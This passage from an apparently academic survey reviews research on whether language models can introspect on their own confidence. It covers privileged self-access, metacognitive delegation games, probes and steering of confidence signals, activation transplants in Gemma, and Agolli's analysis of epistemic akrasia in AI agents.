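The ability was narrow. The models couldn't predict features of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. In predicting whether Llama would change an answer under pressure from a user, Llama was 74.5% accurate and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate. The training also didn't consistently improve results on tests of self-knowledge that were less like the training tasks. Song and colleagues add that Binder and colleagues didn't control for how similar their models were, so some of the models' advantage in predicting themselves may come from differences in what each model can easily learn.

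If the model's margin for error were as wide as the average error of 8.7 points, it could never know that a probability lay in a band only 10 points wide. The measurement is also rough, because Binder and colleagues estimated each probability from 20 samples, which is enough to fix a probability of 0.7 only to within about 10 points.

The two studies are compatible. Training can teach a model to use information about itself that an outsider lacks, but that doesn't show that models use such information without that training. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report simple internal signals and leaves open whether models without this training have privileged access.

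### What should count as introspection

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and is causally linked to that state. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem and describe how it had done so. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which is impossible, and they conclude that such descriptions imitate what human writers say. But when Gemini correctly inferred from its own recent replies that its sampling temperature was low, they accepted this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature had affected the replies on which the inference was based.

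Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with the example of a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone used on them while they slept, and correctly says that they have a fever. The lightweight definition counts this as introspection, although anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues say introspection requires a process that is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less, though it needn't be perfectly reliable.

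They tested the temperature example on two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models, at settings from 0 to 2. Each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, every model nearly always answered "high" when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when it asked for a factual one. In a second experiment, the models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models given the same prompt and sentence.

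This is good evidence that the reports depend on style, but temperature is unusually hard for a model to detect. The program applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network's only evidence about the temperature is the words the program draws. But the network computes the token probabilities itself, so it might have information about them even if it has none about temperature.

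Under the cost condition in Song and colleagues' definition, a model would lack privileged self-access to the token probability of its answer even if it always reported that probability exactly. Anyone with an open model can run it once on the question and read off the probability, which takes less computation than having the model write a report. In practice, the experiments compare the model with a more limited outsider, who sees only the text or the model's past behaviour.

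Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses an internal representation of the review's tone, but nobody would say it is introspecting. They say introspection in this sense requires a second-order process that takes as input a representation of another computation in the same system. They think behaviour alone can't establish that a model has such a process, because every task a model performs involves its internal states.

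Singh and colleagues also re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show privileged access. In one, a model sees sentences with labels that researchers derived from its own activations, then labels new sentences. Simple classifiers given only the input words did about as well as the models. When the researchers derived the labels from a direction in the activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the most common label.

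In the other kind of experiment, researchers ask a model whether they have altered its activations. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) treats the original version as a demonstration of privileged access. But Llama 3.1 70B also reported altered activations when Singh and colleagues had only put strange instructions in the prompt, and it did little better than chance at distinguishing altered activations from strange instructions. It may have detected something unusual without being able to identify whether the cause was in its activations or its input.

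These controls weaken the evidence that models have privileged access, but they do less to show that models lack it. We shouldn't expect a model to be able to report an arbitrary direction in its activations, just as people can't report the activity of an arbitrary group of neurons. A credence affects behaviour more than an arbitrary direction does, so a model might have access to its credences and still fail the test with meaningless labels.

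*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) tested whether models can control their internal states, rather than whether they can report them. A model repeated one sentence for 50 turns and received a score calculated from its activations, without being told what the score measured. An outsider who saw only the text couldn't work out the target. Across four open models, the effects were small and inconsistent. A model may still be able to report a state it can't control, just as people can report a headache they can't control.

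### A shared sense of difficulty

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, applied the outside-observer control directly to confidence. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. The researchers then checked whether, on questions that one model said it could answer and another said it couldn't, the confident model did better.

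Differences in confidence between models barely matched differences in their performance, averaging 0.037 on a set of general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always match. Even these small values mostly reflected differences in overall ability. If a strong model always says yes and a weak model always says no, their answers will appear to predict which of them does better on each question, although neither model has distinguished between questions. Among pairs of models with similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on all but one benchmark.

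Moran and Whiting conclude that on factual questions the models largely agree about which ones look hard, and differ mainly in how hard a question has to look before they say no. The exception was a set of mathematics problems, where models trained to reason at length often solved the problem while deciding whether they could, and based their answer on the result. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because they want to know whether a model can assess an ability without using it. But on Gareth Evans's account, people ordinarily find out what they believe by considering the question itself. If a user wants to know how confident the model is after thinking about a problem, working through the problem is a good way for the model to find out.

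They also compared two ways of predicting whether a model would get a question right. One used the share of 20 runs in which the model itself said it could answer, and the other averaged one prediction from each of the models. The scores again measure how often a right answer ranks above a wrong one, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Benchmark | Model | Its own predictions | Average of all models |
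|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| Mixed exam questions | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Legal reasoning | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

The table is weaker evidence than the comparison of pairs, because averaging many models' predictions removes much of their individual noise. A crowd can therefore do better than a single model even if that model has some private information. The whole study measures success at answering, so it is mainly evidence against models knowing their own track records, and only indirectly evidence against them knowing their credences.

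The models' writing still contained useful information, and on legal reasoning an outsider could use it better than the model did. A simple classifier that counted features such as "maybe" and "wait" in the model's reasoning about its confidence, along with features of the question, scored 0.788, while the model's own predictions did worse than guessing.

### Inferring confidence from choices

A model might use its confidence in decisions even if it describes that confidence badly. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted tests that psychologists use on animals, which can't report how sure they are. In his Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate did on 50 practice questions. It then answers each new question itself or leaves it to the teammate, trying to maximise the number the team gets right. A model that monitors its confidence should delegate the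 questions it is least sure of.

Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length. For models that return token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many recent models still tended to answer the questions they had got right earlier and delegate the others.

He describes this ability as "limited in resolution". After the controls, the correlation between a model's choices and its earlier correctness stayed at or below 0.3 for all 17 models on all four question sets. How widely a model had spread its probability over the possible answers is closer to its confidence than correctness is, and the correlation between this spread and the model's choices reached almost 0.5 for the best model.

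A rough calculation shows how coarse this is. Suppose a model's confidence follows a bell curve, it delegates half the questions, and it bases each choice on a noisy reading of its confidence. A correlation of 0.5 between its confidence and its choices then implies that the noise is about a quarter larger than the spread of the confidence. The model would delegate about 21% of questions on which its confidence was one standard deviation above the cutoff. The mixed zone, again defined as the range in which the chance of delegating falls from 90% to 10%, would contain almost nine tenths of all questions.

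Some of this noise may have causes other than poor access. When the models chose to answer, they gave a different answer than before nearly 30% of the time, so their confidence had probably changed too. Some models also delegated too little, even when their teammate had a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better partner would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

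In a second game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it the answer, and asked for a different one. A model that can predict what it would have said can avoid repeating it. Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers after a neutral request to repeat them and 60% after being told they were wrong. That is half of the possible improvement, (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), and about the best any model achieved. Three OpenAI models passed further checks on both question sets, which suggested they weren't just guessing or picking implausible options.

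Ackerman also found that, in most cases, the models' stated confidence depended more on visible signs of difficulty, and less on the spread of their answer probabilities, than their choices in the game did. So studies of stated confidence may underestimate how much information about their confidence models can use. However, he controlled only for the signs of difficulty he could measure, and not for the choices of a similar model. If a similar model would delegate the same questions, the remaining correlation could come from something about the questions that any model would notice.

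### Poor access and failure at a boundary

Williamson's argument leaves room for good access to one's own credences, except close to a boundary. But a model that judges its confidence only by how hard a question looks can fail to know its confidence anywhere in the band, however far its credence is from 0.8. Its credence may be 0.95 on one easy-looking question and 0.60 on another, and it will write "highly likely" after both. The first report is true, but it isn't knowledge if the model could easily have faced the second question instead.

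The invented agents in the table show that privileged access and luminosity don't always occur together. Each agent's margin equals its largest error, and the outsider sees what an outsider normally could.

| How the agent judges its credence | Its largest error | Outsider's largest error | Privileged access? | Can know "at least 0.8" from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate private reading | 0.02 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.82 |
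| Poor private reading | 0.15 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.95 |
| How hard the question looks | 0.20 | 0.20 | No | 1.00 |
| A printed token probability that anyone can read | 0 | 0 | No | 0.80 |

Both agents with a private reading have privileged access, but neither can always know that its credence is at least 0.8 when it is. The agent with the printout always knows whether its credence is at least 0.8, yet it has no privileged access, since an outsider can read the same figure. So a model can have either luminosity or privileged access without the other. If models do rely on how hard questions look, they resemble the third agent, whose reports are too imprecise for the exact position of a boundary to matter much.

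On general-knowledge questions, Moran and Whiting found a correlation of 0.59 between the models' shared sense of difficulty and how difficult the questions actually were for them. This fell to 0.23 when they left out questions on which nearly all the models succeeded or failed, or nearly all gave the same prediction. Access thus seems weaker on questions that divide the models. This doesn't show that access fails near a boundary, because a particular model's credence in its answer to such a question could be 0.99. Williamson's argument concerns the distance between one agent's credence and a boundary, which none of these studies measured.

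Plotting a model's labels against its own credence, and then against a similar model's credence in the same answer, would test for both failures at once. If the labels switch equally gradually in both plots, there is no sign that the model has private information about its credence. If they switch much more sharply against its own credence, it probably does have such information, and the range of credences where both labels still appear would indicate how close to the boundary the model can tell which side it is on. The comparison works only if the two models' credences differ enough. If they never differ by more than 0.01, the two plots will look almost the same even for a model that can read its own credence to within 0.02.

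## Confidence signals found inside models

Even if a model's labels follow its own credence better than they follow a similar model's credence, the comparison doesn't show how the credence and the label are connected. Researchers study that connection by examining and altering the network's activations. A network processes text in layers. At every token, each layer produces an activation, which is a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes it to the next layer.

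### Probes and steering

A probe turns an activation into a single number. If h is the activation at a chosen layer and token, a linear probe computes

w · h + b,

which means multiplying each number in h by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. To train the probe, researchers collect activations from questions where they already know the quantity they want to predict, such as whether the model's answer was right, and choose the weights that predict it best. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it.

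Steering changes an activation instead of reading it. Researchers take the model's average activation in cases where it was highly confident and subtract its average activation in cases where it wasn't, which gives a vector v. While the model processes a new question, they replace its activation h with h + αv, where α sets the size of the change. If the model then states a higher confidence, adding αv affected what it wrote.

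Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used probes to detect wrong answers in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes worked best on the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For a version of Mistral-7B answering trivia questions, the probe scored 0.85 at ranking right answers above wrong ones, where guessing gives 0.5. Asking the model whether its answer was true and reading the probability of "true" scored 0.66 in the standard version and 0.74 at best. Using the lowest score the model gave any token in the answer reached 0.75.

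Orgad and colleagues trained the probe on answers they had already marked right or wrong, while the model got no such training in judging its answers, so the gap between 0.85 and 0.74 doesn't measure how much information the model has but doesn't report. A probe applied to the end of the question, before the model had written anything, scored 0.76, so much of the signal may reflect how hard the question is. The probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills. On other tasks they did no better than token probabilities, which makes them poor candidates for a general measure of credence.

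The gap can be wider when a model hardly varies its stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Gemma 3 4B gave a rating at or near the maximum for 97.7% of its trivia answers. Its ratings scored 0.554 at separating right answers from wrong, while a probe scored 0.805.

A successful probe shows that an activation contains certain information, but not that the model uses it. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, although the hand doesn't use that information. Orgad and colleagues found cases like this, where a probe could pick out the right answer to a question but the model kept giving a wrong one.

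### The directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A model might contain information about its accuracy without basing its stated confidence on it. Miao and Ungar (2026) investigated this in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and questions that tested mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and truthfulness. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would get a question right in repeated attempts, using activations from a prompt that asked only for an answer. They trained another to predict the confidence the model would state, using activations from a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating. On new questions, the probes for Qwen explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

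Miao and Ungar then compared the directions of the two probes by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles:

cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|).

In Qwen it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, and the average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees for random sets. They report the same separation in all three models and all four sets of questions. They think the models contain good information about their accuracy but fail to use it when stating a confidence.

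Whether stated confidence follows accuracy depends on how the numbers in the activation vary together, as well as on the angle between the two probes. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers that are always equal. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads the first, and a probe with weights (0, 1) reads the second. Their cosine similarity is 0, but they give the same reading on every question.

The angle also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar calculated the directions by subtracting averages instead of training probes, the cosine similarity reached 0.26 with the prompt that asked only for a rating. With a prompt that asked for a rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging confidence. But that prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations at the end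 of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

The steering experiments used notes in the prompt to make a model state anything from very low to very high confidence about the same question. The steering vector was computed from the difference between the resulting activations. Steering Llama along this vector lowered its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 18% in one direction and raised it to 86% in the other. A vector from mathematics problems also worked on the other questions, though only weakly in Qwen. Since the notes influenced how confident the model should sound, the vector may represent an instruction to give a high number rather than a state of being sure.

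Miao and Ungar combined the two tools to improve calibration. For each question, they used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of being right, then steered the model just enough to make its average rating match the estimate. They report a four- to sevenfold improvement, but the calibration errors they list, which are for mathematics problems only, imply a wider range.

| Model | Error before steering (points) | Error after steering (points) | Reduction |
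|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

This is useful engineering and shows that the probe's estimates are good. But it is not evidence that the models can report their own confidence, because a program that printed the probe's estimate and ignored the model's rating should be at least as well calibrated. The errors are also for averages of 50 steered ratings, so a single rating could be further off.

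The steering changed only the rating, since the models solved the problems in separate runs. It therefore doesn't show whether the rating normally depends on the state it is supposed to describe. To test that, a researcher has to change that state and see whether the rating changes with it.

### A rating prepared in advance

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, came closer to such a test by tracing where a rating comes from. They tested whether Gemma 3 27B works out its confidence only after reaching the request for a rating, or does so while processing its answer and stores the result. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions for choosing a confidence label, and a final colon, after which the model wrote the label. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activation at the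 line break can't depend on the request that follows.

Steering at the line break still changed the label. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. In another test, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activations for the answer with averages from other questions, and the stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activation at the line break alone recovered part of the lost confidence.

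Their strongest evidence comes from transplanting activations between questions. They took the line-break activation from a question on which the model had stated low confidence and put it into one on which it had stated high confidence. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. The reverse transplant raised it. Transplants between questions with similar confidence caused some disruption but no comparable shift, so the activation carries information about confidence as well as about the particular answer.

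To trace the route, they used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Preventing the final colon from reading the line break changed the digit in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control block. Preventing the colon from reading the question and answer directly had no more effect than the control. Preventing the line break from reading the answer changed about 20% of the digits, and this effect appeared in earlier layers. So information seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

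Kumaran and colleagues think this is the main route but not the only one. With the longer prompt, preventing the colon from attending to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also passed through the hundred or more tokens in between. The line break played a similar role on mathematics and exam questions and in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, which reasons at length before answering, most of the tests also suggested that the line break played this role, but disrupting it had little effect because the reasoning provided other routes.

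They also found places, such as the token just after the line break, where probes could read the model's confidence but steering had no effect on the rating.

The model stores more at the line break than the token probability of the answer. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together accounted for only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break accounted for 38%. Steering at the token just before the answer, where the network computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, didn't change the rating. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the stored state is an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

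De Rizzo's second device registers whatever the thermometer reads, and the final colon appears to register the state at the line break in a similar way. How far the comparison holds depends on which quantity is the model's credence. If the credence is the token probability, the state at the line break is a poor copy of it, more like another thermometer in a different part of the liquid. If the credence is the stored state itself, the colon does register it, but the experiments don't show the exact equality that De Rizzo's matching principle requires. A noisy reading could have produced all these results.

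The stored state may also be only a rating prepared in advance. The model could report such a rating accurately even if it didn't measure how sure the model was. If the state at the line break is a credence, it should affect other things the model does, such as whether it answers at all.

### Confidence and decisions

In their study of declining to answer, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B just before it chose between four answers and a fifth option to decline. The model declined less often when steered towards high confidence and more often when steered towards low confidence. They attributed most of the effect to a shift of probability between the answers and the option to decline, rather than to a change in how the model used its confidence.

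The way they built the steering vector weakens this evidence. They compared 25 questions on which the best answer was far more probable than declining (0.64 against 0.12 on average) with 25 on which the two were about equally probable (0.29 against 0.27). A vector built from this comparison would probably widen or narrow the gap between answering and declining, whether or not the model has a separate state of confidence that drives the choice.

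Their statistical controls are more informative. They checked whether a model's decisions to decline could be explained by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs, by how easily a search could find relevant text, or by the question's topic and wording. The model's own confidence had an effect about ten times as large as the effects of these alternatives. So its decisions didn't depend only on visible signs of difficulty, although the controls didn't include the confidence of a near-identical model.

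Probes at the token just before the choice suggested that token probability and stated confidence each reflect only part of a richer internal state. But in the trivia experiment, steering Gemma just before its answer didn't change its stated confidence. These results don't contradict each other, because the two experiments used different kinds of questions. Still, the state that determines whether Gemma answers may not be the one that determines its stated confidence.

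A steeper relation appears when a model has to decide whether to take advice. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They measured its confidence as the probability of the chosen option, flattened with a temperature of 3.3. They then hid its answer, told it that another model (which they had invented) had chosen the other latitude, stated that model's accuracy, and asked Gemma to choose again.

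As initial confidence rose, the share of changed answers fell along an S-shaped curve, which fitted the data far better than a straight line (R² of 0.96 against 0.69). The table shows the confidence at which this share fell below one half. Above that level, Gemma usually kept its answer despite the advice. The last column gives values corrected for the flattening.

| Stated accuracy of the other model | Ideal agent keeps its answer above | Gemma usually keeps its answer above | The same point without flattening |
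|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.9997 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.99997 |

The ideal agent follows Bayes' rule. If its initial confidence is x and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, its new confidence is

x(1 − a) / (x(1 − a) + (1 − x)a),

which is above one half exactly when x is greater than a. Gemma gave way far too readily. It often dropped answers it was 70% confident in because of an adviser no better than a coin toss. Across all the accuracies they tested, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while supporting advice moved it by almost the right amount.

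In the transitions that Kumaran and colleagues call "cliff-like", the rate at which Gemma changed its answer fell from 90% to 10% of its maximum over a span of between 24 and 37 points of confidence, calculated from the slopes they report. That is much narrower than the 88 points for GPT-4o's decisions to decline, but with two options, confidence in the chosen one normally varies only between 50% and 100%. When the other model's answer was hidden too, so that Gemma received no advice, the rate fell linearly as confidence rose.

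Even a perfectly sharp switch would not show that a model knows its confidence. The ideal agent switches at a single point by comparing the strength of its own evidence with the strength of the advice. It can do this without recording either strength, just as a pair of scales can tip without recording either weight.

The steep curve relates token probability to reliance, since keeping an answer against advice is one way of relying on it. It does not measure how reports of confidence relate to the confidence they describe. De Rizzo's threshold principle concerns a person's confidence that they have a belief, while Gemma's behaviour is more like a threshold for having the belief. Even so, there is no single threshold, because the token probability at which Gemma keeps its answer rises with the adviser's accuracy.

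How often GPT-4o declined to answer changed more gradually with its token probability, as did Llama's average rating with the strength of steering. Neither result rules out a sharp switch in individual cases, since averaging over questions can make a sharp switch look gradual.

It is also unclear whether the steep curve would appear in an ordinary conversation, where a model can see its earlier answer. When Kumaran and colleagues left the answer visible, Gemma changed it after opposing advice in 39% of cases, compared with 85% when they hid it. Across all kinds of advice, seeing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on average.

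### Information that a model contains, uses and can report

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic* (Agolli, 2026) has terms for these differences. A system contains information if someone could recover it from the system's internal states. It uses information if the information affects which conclusions the system reaches and which it keeps when someone challenges them. Information is available to the system's self-assessment if it affects the system's judgements about whether its conclusions are justified.

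Agolli cites Orgad and colleagues' figures of 0.85 for the probe and 0.74 for asking the model as evidence that models contain information about their errors that they don't report. The steep response to advice is evidence that they use some of this information. Agolli relies partly on Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) for the limits of what is available to models. Lindsey injected activation patterns for known concepts into Claude models, and the best of them, Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable conditions. Singh and colleagues later questioned this kind of experiment with their tests of Llama 3.1 70B.

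If a signal guides which conclusions an agent keeps but isn't available to its self-assessment, the agent may believe something while judging the belief unjustified. Agolli argues that deferring to the self-assessment and giving up the belief, as many people would advise, can make the agent worse. In Agolli's example, a usually reliable evaluator warns an agent that its reasoning is probably defective.

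Suppose the agent receives 1,000 such warnings, 900 accurate and 100 mistaken. It earns a point for keeping a well-founded conclusion, loses a point for keeping an ill-founded one, and scores 0 for giving up a conclusion. An agent that always defers to the warnings scores 0, and one that always ignores them scores −800. Now suppose an internal signal is present in 95 of the 100 well-founded cases and 45 of the 900 ill-founded ones. If the agent keeps its conclusion only when the signal is present, it scores 95 − 45 = 50.

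Agolli then gives the agent a self-assessment that can't use this signal but has some evidence of its own. The self-assessment is correct in 920 of the 1,000 cases. Yet it rejects 101 of the conclusions that the agent keeps, and 57 of those are well-founded. If the agent gave up all 101, its score would drop from 50 to 37. The self-assessment is reliable overall, but not where it would overrule the agent, because in most of those cases the signal has detected something that the self-assessment missed.

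Of the 101 conclusions that the self-assessment rejects, 44 are ill-founded, compared with only one of the 39 it approves. Agolli therefore recommends that the agent keep the rejected conclusions for now but check them before reporting them. The numbers are invented and show only that such an agent is possible. If the signal were present in 180 of the 900 ill-founded cases instead of 45, the agent would score −85 by following it and would do better to defer.

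Agolli doesn't claim that any current model is like this. The experiments measure whether answers are correct, but the argument depends on a signal of whether the reasoning was sound, and sound reasoning from misleading information can lead to a false conclusion. The experiments also don't show that a single signal both guides what a model keeps after a credible warning and remains unavailable to its self-assessment.

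The two experiments on Gemma come close to this combination. Token probability strongly predicted whether the 12-billion-parameter version would give way to advice, and it accounted for little of the variation in the 27-billion-parameter version's stated confidence. But the experiments used different models and different kinds of questions, and token probability could still influence stated confidence even though the two were only weakly related.

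Agolli proposes a direct test using steering. Researchers would keep the warning fixed and change the internal signal, then see whether the model changes which conclusions it keeps without changing its judgement of whether they are justified. They would then keep the signal strong and vary the evaluator's track record, to see whether only the judgement changes. If both happened, the model would be relying on a signal that it couldn't take into account when judging its conclusions.
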